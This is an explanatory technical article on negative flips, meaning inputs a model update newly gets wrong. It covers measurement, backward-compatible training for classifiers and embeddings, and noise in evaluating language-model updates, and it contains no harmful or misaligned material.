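# Negative flips and backward-compatible training in model updates

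## What negative flips are and why better models produce them

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a machine-learning model got right and the new version gets wrong. Negative flips occur even when the new version is more accurate overall. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), the Amazon paper that formalised the problem for image recognition, gives a typical case in which a larger classifier replaces a smaller one. Both classifiers assign each photograph to one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The old model, the 18-layer ResNet-18, mislabels 30.24% of the test photographs, and the new one, the 50-layer ResNet-50, mislabels 25.85%. The update lowers the error rate (the share of test inputs that a model gets wrong), but 4.89% of the photographs, or about 2,450 of the 50,000 in the test set, went from a right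 label to a wrong one.

The two error rates and the share of negative flips are enough to fill in the rest by subtraction:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | Both right: 64.87% | Negative flips: 4.89% |
| Old model wrong | Positive flips: 9.28% | Both wrong: 20.96% |

Positive flips are inputs that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all test inputs that are negative flips, here 4.89%. Studies can only be compared directly if they use the same denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which finds negative flips in recent updates of open language models, divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right. Calculated that way, the ResNet figure would be 7.0%.

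The two networks mostly fail on the same pictures. If their mistakes were independent, only about 8% of the pictures would be mislabeled by both, but the actual figure is 21%. Even so, nearly one in five of the new model's mistakes is on a picture the old model labeled correctly. Yan and colleagues give the example of software that manages a personal photo collection. The owner doesn't see the average accuracy and notices only that pictures that used to have the right label now have a wrong one.

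### What two error rates leave open

The gain in accuracy equals the positive flips minus the negative flips: 9.28 − 4.89 = 4.39 percentage points. The two models' error rates determine this difference but barely constrain how many flips of each kind occur. With the same error rates, ResNet-50 could have produced no negative flips, or all of its errors could have been negative flips.

In 2016, *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues at Google, described a hypothetical classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. In the best case, the successor keeps every correct answer and fixes errors on 1% of the inputs, so 1% of the results change. In the worst case, it fixes the old classifier's errors on 10% of the inputs but makes new errors on another 9%, so 19% of the results change. The paper calls the share of results that change in either direction "churn".

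They wanted less churn for two reasons. Needless changes in predictions disorient users and disrupt software that takes the predictions as input. Churn also makes it harder to tell whether the new model is better. In the best case, every difference between the two models favours the new one, and a tester has to label only ten differences to establish the improvement. In the worst case, a given difference favours the new model with a probability of 10 in 19, and the tester has to label almost 1,000.

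Churn counts both the errors an update fixes and the errors it introduces. Yan and colleagues narrowed the concern to the harmful changes, which brought it close to the older software engineering idea of a regression, a deterioration that follows an update. Programmers worry about regressions even when a release is better overall, because one changed behaviour can break whatever depends on it. According to Yan and colleagues, this is why companies update their trained models only occasionally, even though researchers steadily publish better ones.

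### Why training does not settle which inputs go wrong

For each input, a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax, a standard formula, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. The training loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is usually the average of −log *p* over all training examples, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An optimiser lowers this average in many small steps by adjusting the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its outputs.

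Negative flips arise because a model's average loss stays the same when its losses on two examples are swapped. Suppose a task has two classes and only two pictures. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the first picture and 0.4 on the second, and model B does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.51 and get one picture right, but replacing A with B causes a negative flip on the first picture and a positive flip on the second. Because the loss doesn't refer to the old model, ordinary training doesn't favour preserving A's right answers.

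Real networks have a great deal of room for such swaps. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare the situation to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many settings of the weights reach nearly the same score on examples held out from training, and if that score is the only criterion, the choice among them is arbitrary. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, they varied details such as the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary held-out data but differently on tests of behaviour important in real use.

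The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, among other things. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested the effect of this randomness on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each source of randomness, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. But any two of the networks disagreed, on average, on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test pictures, whichever source had varied.

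This happens because training is extremely sensitive to small changes. Summers and Dinneen fixed all the randomness and changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number can register. After three passes through the training data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten points. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. Repeating the experiment with other weights produced roughly as much variation between networks as any other source of randomness. So almost any difference between two training runs will tend to produce different networks with similar average accuracy.

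Fixing the random seed does not always make training runs agree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, using identical initial weights and data order. Runs on an ordinary processor agreed on every test picture, but runs on graphics processors, which are used for most training, disagreed on 3.7% of the pictures because the hardware does not repeat its calculations exactly. A real update also changes the data or the network on purpose, which is a far larger disturbance than changing one digit of a number.

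Bhojanapalli and colleagues also ran the comparison on ImageNet, where independent runs of one 50-layer network all reached about 76% accuracy but disagreed with each other on 15.2% of the pictures. That figure overstates the flips, since it includes pictures that two runs get wrong in different ways. Among the pictures that one run got right, the other disagreed on 5.87%, or about 4.5% of all test pictures. This is the NFR of replacing one run with another when only the randomness in training differs.

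### How many flips an untreated update produces

Yan and colleagues had found much the same with a deeper network. Two copies of ResNet-152, differing only in their initial weights, both score 78.3% on ImageNet but differ on 10.4% of the pictures. Because their accuracy is equal, positive and negative flips must balance, so replacing one copy with the other implies an NFR of about 5.2%. This assumes that wherever the copies differ, one is right and the other wrong. If the 10.4% includes pictures that both get wrong in different ways, the NFR is lower. For the smaller ResNet-18, Yan and colleagues report the NFR directly, as 6.44%.

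Switching to a much better model reduces negative flips but doesn't eliminate them. Replacing AlexNet, an early and fairly weak network, with ResNet-152 cuts the error rate sharply but still leaves an NFR of about 3%. Yan and colleagues compared ten well-known architectures in this way, using each as both the old model and the new one. The NFR was above zero in every pairing, and in many it was of the same order of magnitude as the gain in accuracy.

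They then varied one feature of the update at a time, again on ImageNet. The figures below are for ordinary training, with no attempt to prevent flips. The last column is calculated from the others by subtraction.

| What changed in the update | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training run (ResNet-18 twice) | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
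| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Larger network of another design (ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161) | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
| Twice as many training pictures per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| Larger network and more training pictures | 35.34% | 23.81% | 3.56% | 15.09% |
| 1,000 classes in place of 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 3.70% |

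In the first three rows, which share the same old error rate, the NFR falls as the new model improves. This is expected, because a model with fewer errors has fewer that can occur on examples the old model got right. But the decline is gradual. Even the update in the fifth row, which removes about a third of all errors, causes negative flips on 3.56% of the test set.

The last row is a different case. Its test covers only the 500 classes that the old model knew, and the new model does worse on them because it has 500 more wrong answers to choose from. Its owner may well accept that in return for covering more classes, but users of the original classes get more errors. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. When they added classes to an ImageNet model in the ordinary way, they measured an NFR of 9.15%, while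 the error rate on the original classes rose by less than three points.

Some inputs are more likely to flip than others. Yan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each prediction from the spread among several separately trained networks. Negative flips had relatively high uncertainty, but their values overlapped heavily with those of pictures that did not flip.

### Starting from the same weights

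Developers often start with a model already trained on a large, general dataset and continue training it on the data they care about, which is called fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting model might seem likely to make the same mistakes.

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips between two models fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Both models started from weights trained on ImageNet and had the same architecture and training data. Their error rates were 40.69% and 41.06%, and the negative flip rate (NFR) was 7.77%, so a shared starting point does not prevent negative flips. We can't conclude from this rate that fine-tuning makes flips worse, because iNaturalist is a harder task than ImageNet.

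When only the data change, the new model can stay closer to the old one by starting from its final weights. In the experiment with twice as many pictures per class, this lowered the NFR from 3.98% to 3.28% compared with training from scratch. But it also raised the new model's error rate from 23.65% to 24.92% and reduced the positive flips from 8.91% to 6.94%. When the update added classes, starting from the old weights made almost no difference to the NFR (7.96% against 8.05%).

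Language models behave similarly. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa-large with five different seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, accuracy averaged 85% and barely varied between runs, but their figures imply that replacing one run with another would produce negative flips on 2.6% of the questions. On a harder task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the implied rate is above 10%.

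Some flips have causes other than luck, though. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) averaged results over many training runs of smaller and larger language models and still found some inputs on which the larger ones did worse.

### Fewer errors and fewer flips are separate goals

Yan and colleagues note that lowering the error rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering the NFR.

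Many negative flips are avoidable because models with the same error rate can make different errors. A developer could in principle choose, from many equally accurate candidates, the one whose mistakes overlap most with the old model's. This would lower the negative flip rate (NFR) without changing the error rate. In practice, focal distillation, the remedy that Yan and colleagues propose, removes most of the flips between two ResNet-18 models with almost no loss of accuracy.

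Higher accuracy is not enough to prevent negative flips, as the move from AlexNet to ResNet-152 shows. Every negative flip is by definition an error of the new model, so the negative flip rate (NFR) can never exceed the new model's error rate. Lowering the error rate therefore reduces the maximum possible NFR, but it guarantees no flips only when the error rate reaches zero.

A developer can also reach an NFR of zero by copying the old model, but this doesn't improve accuracy. Reducing only negative flips is therefore as incomplete a goal as reducing only errors. Yan and colleagues use the term positive-congruent training for any method that aims to reduce both.

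Distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs, is a milder alternative to copying. Distilling the old model into the new one makes their predictions more similar and so tends to reduce negative flips. But plain distillation encourages agreement on every input, including those the old model got wrong, so the update loses some of its positive flips.

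## Choosing what must stay the same after an update

An update that kept everything about the old model would also keep its mistakes, so whoever replaces a model has to decide what to preserve. Researchers have used "backward-compatible" for at least three aims: letting people keep trusting the model where they trusted it before, keeping data that the old model computed usable, and keeping each correct answer correct. A method can achieve one of these aims and completely miss another. *CoReS* (2021), which is about keeping old data usable, describes that aim as substantially different from making classifiers compatible, although both follow the same general principle.

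### What users have learned to expect

People who work with a model learn when to rely on it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how an update affects that knowledge. A workshop version of the study, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which discharged patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions about those patients.

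To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues built a web game in which paid workers judged whether box-like objects were defective. An automated assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The game assigned the true labels at random, so workers could not learn to recognise a defect and could only learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

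Marvin started at 80% accuracy, and halfway through the 150 rounds an update raised this to 85%. For some workers, Marvin's errors stayed within the same category of objects. For others, the category shrank, say from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. Updates without new errors raised earnings, but the third group earned less than workers who received no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

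The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the better model would therefore add 15 cents, less than the cost of accepting one wrong recommendation. Bansal and colleagues chose the steep penalty to imitate high-stakes work. Where mistakes do less harm, a more accurate model could be a net benefit despite its new errors.

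An update is locally compatible with a user's expectations if the new model is right on every input where the user trusts the model and the old one was right. It is globally compatible if the new model is right wherever the old one was, which means that it has no negative flips. Global compatibility protects all users, whatever they have learned about when to trust the model. A low rate of negative flips may not, since the flips could all fall on one group, such as elderly patients.

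Ordinary training rarely comes close to global compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved performance in every case, but the new classifiers kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' correct answers. These updates are extreme, because a model trained on 200 examples is likely to get many answers right by luck, so they are weak evidence of what happens when one well-trained model replaces another.

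The remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose is a penalty for new errors. If *L* is the usual training loss on an example, the new loss is

*L* + λ · [old model right] · *L*

The bracket equals 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, an error on an example that the old model got right adds twice as much to the loss as the same error elsewhere. On all three tasks, moderate values of λ made the new model more compatible with little loss of performance, while higher values reduced performance more. Bansal and colleagues also tried distillation from the old model, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and gave less reliable probabilities.

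The penalty has had mixed results on larger networks. When Yan and colleagues tested the same weighting while training a network a second time, it lowered the NFR from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, where the new model's error rate also rose by more than four points. They found it hard to choose a λ that gave enough weight to the old model's correct answers without pushing the network to memorise them.

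### When new data break old behaviour

Software can depend on a model's behavior as much as people do. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, studied both kinds of dependence and the updates that disrupt them. They began with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on a credit-risk task. When they retrained it on identical data with a different random seed, the new model got wrong 5.5% of the cases the old one had got right.

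They then imitated a common kind of update, in which a team trains its first model on a small, carefully checked dataset and later adds a much larger one with cheaper labels, for instance from web pages or crowd workers. These labels often contain errors that cluster in one part of the data. In one experiment, they trained the old model on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and the new one on 50,000, in which they had swapped some of the car and truck labels. With 30% of these labels swapped, the new model was still more accurate than the old one, both overall and on cars and trucks. But the share of its errors that the old model had not made was noticeably larger than after retraining on data without swapped labels. When they swapped more than 40%, accuracy on cars and trucks began to fall while overall accuracy still improved.

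Checking the accuracy of each class can miss a drop in accuracy on a smaller group of examples. Srivastava and colleagues trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and reversed some of the labels on reviews of comedies. When they reversed between 40% and 47% of those labels, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. A tester who hadn't thought of sorting the reviews by genre could still have found the fault by reading the negative flips.

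Bad labels can also harm classes they don't involve. When the researchers added pictures of the digit 0 with the label "6", negative flips increased on 2, 5 and 9 as well as on 6. In the experiment with cars and trucks, Bansal and colleagues' penalty improved both accuracy and compatibility. But accuracy on those two classes often remained below overall accuracy, and it didn't reach the level achieved with clean labels.

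This affects other software. For example, a finance department might read receipts from expense claims with a character-recognition model and compare the company names with a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" spelled with zeros. Srivastava and colleagues updated a character-recognition model with data in which 25% of the labels for easily confused characters, such as the letter o and the digit 0, were wrong. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had not altered its labels.

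From the accuracy on each character, they calculated how often the reader would get at least one character wrong in a name on the list. For "Nlke", with an l in place of the i, the figure rose from 55% to 86.4%. The estimate treats errors on different characters as independent, and nobody ran the system on real receipts. By this estimate, the department would have installed a better reader and caught fewer fakes. Srivastava and colleagues add that new errors on a test set don't always matter in practice, because some test inputs may rarely occur in use.

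### Vectors already in storage

A search system's database holds embeddings computed by the old model. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes from an image or a text. Training places the vectors of similar items close together, so a system can look for pictures of the same person by comparing distances between vectors. The system computes vectors for its whole collection, called the gallery, in advance. When a user submits a new picture, called the query, the system computes its vector and looks for the nearest ones in the gallery.

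Vectors from two separately trained models usually cannot be compared, because nothing in the training of one matches its directions to the other's. To replace a model, engineers therefore normally have to run the new one on every item in the gallery, which in some cases holds billions of images. This process is called backfilling. Other models may also take the vectors as input and need retraining when the vectors change. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that this dependence often stretches a migration to months or even quarters.

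Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, set out to make backfilling unnecessary by training the new model so that its vectors fit among the old ones. Their strict criterion compares distances for every pair of images *a* and *b*:

- If *a* and *b* show the same person, the distance from new(*a*) to old(*b*) must be no greater than the distance from old(*a*) to old(*b*).
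- If they show different people, it must be no smaller.

A large gallery contains too many pairs to check, so Shen and colleagues count the new model as compatible if searching the old gallery with new query vectors is more accurate than searching it with old ones.

Their method, backward-compatible training (BCT), relies on the classifier that the old model used during its own training. Such a network has two parts: one turns a picture into a vector, and a classifier then assigns the vector to a person. BCT trains the new network with its own classifier as usual, but it also passes the new vectors to the old classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The total loss is

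*L*(new classifier, new vectors) + λ · *L*(old classifier, new vectors)

The added term, which Shen and colleagues call the influence loss, is small when the old classifier can recognise people from the new vectors. This requires the new network to put each person's pictures roughly where the old model put them. The old classifier has no weights for people who appear only in the new training data, so Shen and colleagues create weights for each of these people by averaging the old model's vectors for that person's pictures.

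They tested BCT on face recognition. They trained the old model on half of the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity pictures, and the new model on all of them. In the table, "search" is the share of people the system correctly finds in the gallery when it is set to give false matches in 1% of searches for people who are not there. "Verification" is the share of same-person pairs it accepts when it also accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. For verification, each of the two models in a row processes one side of every pair.

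| Query model | Gallery model | Search | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.34% | 77.86% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for distance from the old vectors | Old | 0.50% | 3.10% |
| New, BCT with the old training data | Old | 67.23% | 80.25% |
| New, BCT with all training data | Old | 70.70% | 80.59% |
| New, BCT with all training data | Same as query | 74.40% | 85.58% |
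| New, ordinary training | Same as query | 76.88% | 86.96% |

Without compatibility training, the new model could not use the old gallery. Pulling each new vector towards the old vector for the same picture barely helped. Without recomputing anything, BCT gave about 65% of the possible improvement in search, but only 30% in verification. Even after a full backfill, the compatible model was 2.5 points behind the ordinary one in search and 1.4 points behind in verification.

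BCT failed when the old and new models used very different training losses. Searching the old gallery with the new model gave 45.46% accuracy, below the old model's own 54.16%. It also failed when the new network, unlike the old one, could produce only non-negative numbers, which reduced search accuracy to 17.73%. Shen and colleagues trained a chain of three models, each compatible with the one before. The third searched the first one's gallery with 36.10% accuracy, above the first model's 22.57% but below the second's 39.00%.

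### Compatible embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Many teams now use embedding models trained by other organisations, so they can't add a term to the training loss. They can instead leave the new model unchanged and convert its vectors. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) fits a small function to a sample of items that have both old and new vectors, then uses it to convert each new query's vector into the old model's space. On text collections and a gallery of a million images, this recovered 95% to 99% of the recall of a full recomputation and added less than 10 microseconds per query. The job-matching system uses a similar linear conversion for the models that take its vectors as input, and live tests found no loss in the system's metrics.

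In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) avoid both the extra loss and the learned conversion by using a classifier's class scores as the vector. If two models list the same classes in the same order, each position has the same meaning in both. The vectors grow with the number of classes, so the method stores only the largest entries. It also requires both models to be trained as classifiers on shared classes, and many embedding models are not trained this way.

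Most teams will recompute the gallery eventually, and search can get much worse while they do it. In *RELAY*, Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026) compared 13 methods on systems that find pictures from text descriptions. One upgrade replaced CLIP, an older image-and-text model, with a model from the Qwen family. With BT², a descendant of BCT, the right picture came first for 61.27% of queries before any of the gallery was recomputed, 13.81% when a tenth of it had been, and 72.32% when all of it had been. The new vectors tended to receive higher similarity scores, which pushed relevant old ones down the ranking. Converting the scores for old and new vectors to a common scale raised the 13.81% to 61.42% without changing any vector.

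Wang and colleagues' method, RELAY, first trains the part of the new model that handles queries to work with the old gallery. It then freezes that part and trains the part that encodes pictures to match it. In the CLIP upgrade, the new queries raised accuracy on the old gallery from 50.09% to 59.74%. After the gallery was recomputed and the query part was trained a final time, accuracy reached 72.18%, compared with 73.15% for a model trained without regard for compatibility. The gap was under one point in all three upgrades they tested, so compatibility reduced accuracy less than it did in Shen and colleagues' search test, although the tasks differ.

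The same comparison shows that compatibility depends heavily on the new model's starting point. New models built on a different base and trained without regard to compatibility scored below 0.1% on the old gallery. One that started from the old model's weights scored 67.45%, better than the old system's 61.05%. RELAY reached 71.28% in that upgrade, so much of its gain there probably came from further training on this kind of picture.

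None of this makes an old gallery as good as a new one. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing old vectors only postpones the work of recomputing them, which a complete migration still requires. With compatible embeddings, a team can introduce the new model immediately and recompute the old vectors gradually, or decide that the remaining improvement isn't worth the work.

### Individual correct answers

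A new model can work well with an old gallery and still make errors its predecessor didn't. When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with BCT, the NFR was 6.39%, compared with 6.44% for ordinary training. But the error rate was also slightly lower, and negative flips rose from 30.5% to 30.9% of the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent.

Ricci and colleagues included BCT in their 2025 experiments on negative flips, in which the new model learns twice as many classes as the old one. The first row of the table gives Yan and colleagues' result, and the rows below it give the NFR for these updates.

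| Update | Ordinary training | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same network trained again | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| ImageNet, more classes | 9.15% | 8.99% |
| ImageNet, more classes and a larger network | 6.14% | 5.71% |
| CIFAR-100, more classes | 14.04% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-100, more classes and a larger network | 12.20% | 13.58% |
| CIFAR-100, more classes, retraining only the classifier of a pretrained network | 7.08% | 6.64% |

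BCT lowered the NFR by less than half a point in four cases and raised it by about a point in the other two.

This is because the influence loss uses the old classifier's weights and the true labels, but doesn't record which pictures the old model got right. A picture the old model recognised therefore counts the same as one it missed. Like the ordinary loss, the influence loss is also an average, so gains on some pictures can offset losses on others. Search accuracy is an average too, so Shen and colleagues' practical test can't measure how many previously successful searches now fail.

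Preserving correct answers doesn't guarantee that stored vectors stay usable. Suppose an engineer rotates all of a model's vectors and rotates its classifier to match. Every predicted label stays the same, so there are no negative flips, but the new vectors can't be meaningfully compared with the ones already in the database.

### Matching the goal to the system

When a model advises people, an update should protect its correct answers on the kinds of input where users have come to trust it. The team has to identify these inputs and count negative flips on them separately, because an overall rate can hide a cluster. Telling users what has changed can also help, but Bansal and colleagues warn that frequent updates make it impractical to keep retraining users, and that the changes often can't be summarised in a form people can understand.

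When other software applies fixed rules to a model's output, its owners can test the new model on the inputs those rules depend on, such as the names on the fraud list. If many unknown programs use the model, nobody can list all these inputs, so a low NFR across a broad test set is a more realistic goal, as it is for a classifier whose labels go straight to the public. These systems need positive-congruent training, and compatible vectors won't help them.

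A search system with a large gallery needs the new model's vectors to be compatible with the old ones, at least until it has recomputed the whole gallery. BCT and its successors suit a team that trains its own model, while a learned conversion suits a team that uses somebody else's model. If the gallery is small, recomputing it is simpler and gives better results.

Some products need more than one of these. If photo software both labels and searches pictures, its developers have to keep the labels correct and the vectors comparable, and test for each separately. They may also have to check properties that ordinary test inputs don't reveal, such as resistance to deliberately misleading pictures.

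## Measuring flips and separating them from noise

To count flips, a tester runs the old and new models on the same inputs and compares the results. Suppose a test has 10,000 inputs, and the old model gets 8,000 right and the new one 8,500. Both are right on 7,600 inputs and both are wrong on 1,100. That leaves 400 negative flips and 900 positive flips. The common measures all use these four counts but divide by different totals.

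| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | negative flips / all inputs | 400 / 10,000 = 4% |
| NFR among old successes | negative flips / inputs the old model got right | 400 / 8,000 = 5% |
| Relative NFR | NFR / (old accuracy × new error rate) | 0.04 / (0.80 × 0.15) = 33% |
| Churn | (negative flips + positive flips) / all inputs | 1,300 / 10,000 = 13% |
| Backward trust compatibility | both right / inputs the old model got right | 7,600 / 8,000 = 95% |
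| Backward error compatibility | both wrong / inputs the new model got wrong | 1,100 / 1,500 = 73% |

### Choosing a denominator

Most papers divide the number of negative flips by the total number of inputs, as Yan and colleagues did for images. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) does the same for language tasks such as recognising paraphrases, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) for programs that analyse sentence structure, and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) for updates of large language models. Sheng and Lu instead divide by the number of inputs the old model got right. So do Bansal and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues, since trust compatibility is one minus the NFR among those inputs.

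The two rates are close when the old model is accurate. If the old model had been right on only 2,000 inputs, the same 400 flips would still give an NFR of 4%, but the new model would have got 20% of those inputs wrong.

Relative NFR allows comparisons between tasks of different difficulty. If the two models' errors were independent, the new model would be wrong on 15% of the 8,000 inputs the old model got right, which is 12% of all inputs. The actual NFR of 4% is a third of that. When Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice, the NFR was 7.77% on iNaturalist and 6.44% on ImageNet. The relative NFRs were closer, at 31.9% and 30.5%, so most of the difference in NFR comes from iNaturalist being harder. Moving to ResNet-50 instead of retraining ResNet-18 lowered the NFR by about a quarter, but the relative NFR was still 27.1%, so the drop came mainly from the larger network making fewer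 errors of any kind.

A relative NFR of 33% is therefore ordinary for an update with no attempt to prevent flips. Independent errors are an unrealistic standard, because both versions tend to fail on the same inputs. The measure can also exceed 100%. It would be 125% if all 1,500 of the new model's errors fell on inputs the old model got right.

Srivastava and colleagues introduced error compatibility because trust compatibility is not very informative for a very accurate model. Suppose a later version makes only 100 errors, 90 of them on inputs the old model got right. Trust compatibility is almost 99%, but error compatibility is only 10%, so software written to catch the old model's mistakes would catch few of the new model's. Cai and colleagues report the complement of error compatibility, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, and call it negative flip impact. In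 the main example it is 27%.

These measures can rank the same results differently. When Cai and colleagues replaced one type of sentence parser with another, the NFR was 3.84% scored by whole sentence and 2.14% scored by individual word. But negative flips made up 11% of the new parser's errors on whole sentences and 26% of its errors on words.

Publishing the four counts would let readers calculate whichever measure they need and check the reported figures. For their retrained credit-risk models, Srivastava and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.5%, a trust compatibility of 94.5% and an error compatibility of 78.3%. These figures are inconsistent, because with that accuracy and trust compatibility, error compatibility should be about 87%.

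Churn has two definitions. One counts only the inputs that switch between right and wrong, which gives the 13% in the example. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) uses the complement, which it calls total compatibility (87% here). The other definition, used by Cormier and colleagues, Bhojanapalli and colleagues and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), counts every changed prediction, including a change from one wrong answer to another. If the models gave different wrong answers on 300 of the 1,100 inputs that both got wrong, churn would be 16% under this definition. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that changes between wrong answers matter because people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. They propose adding these changes to the negative flips, which would give 7%. The two definitions coincide when there are only two possible answers.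 Free text needs other measures because two correct answers can be worded differently.

All of these measures require each prediction to be classed as right or wrong. A model that estimates a patient's risk produces a number, so the tester has to choose a cut-off before applying them. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) warns that a poorly chosen cut-off can make a good model score badly on trust compatibility.

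### Why one answer per question is unreliable

An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, weighted by probability, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

Let *p* be the probability that a model answers a question correctly. If two versions have the same *p*, the chance that the old one is right and the new one wrong is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 9% when *p* is 0.9 and 25% when *p* is 0.5. Suppose both versions get 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs in the example right half the time. Those inputs would produce about 250 negative flips and 250 positive flips, even though the update didn't change accuracy on them. Only about 150 of the 400 negative flips would then come from the update. The accuracy gain would still be about right, because the chance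 flips cancel out.

The effect can be larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses an example, for a different calculation, in which *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is then one sixth, so comparing a model with itself would give an NFR of about 17%.

Many testers avoid random answers by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Sheng and Lu did this, so their flips are repeatable. But greedy decoding can turn a small change in probability into a complete reversal and hide a large one. On a true-or-false question, a fall in the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to 0.49 produces a negative flip, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer unchanged. Miller advises against reducing randomness this way. In one of Miller's examples, it removes the variation between repeated answers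 but triples the variation between questions, which asking each question more times can't reduce.

Greedy answers also depend on details that testers rarely control. Many models receive a hidden instruction containing today's date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. Moving only the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of questions between right and wrong. Processing questions in batches of 8 instead of 32 switched 4.2%. Between random pairs of dates from 2024 to 2026, the median was 6.6%, while accuracy moved by only 2.3 percentage points. If half of the one-day switches are from right to wrong, running the same model a day later gives an NFR of about 2%.

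### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem because a change in a patient's questionnaire score after therapy may be no larger than the questionnaire's measurement error. They use the Reliable Change Index (RCI), which Jacobson and Truax proposed in 1991. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the RCI to language models by treating each question as a patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements.

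The study used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. A quarter came from each of physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, a minor update, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, a new generation. Each model answered every question ten times with random sampling. For the Llama update, the calculation runs as follows:

1. For each question and model, find *p*, now the share of the ten answers that are right.
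2. Estimate each model's reliability, *r*. Split the ten answers at random into two sets of five and correlate the questions' scores in one set with their scores in the other. Correct for the sets being half the full length, repeat for 1,000 random splits and take the median. This gives 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.
3. Calculate the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of *p* across questions times √(1 − *r*). It estimates how far a question's score would typically vary by chance. The results are 0.058 and 0.062.
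4. Combine them into the standard error of a difference: √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
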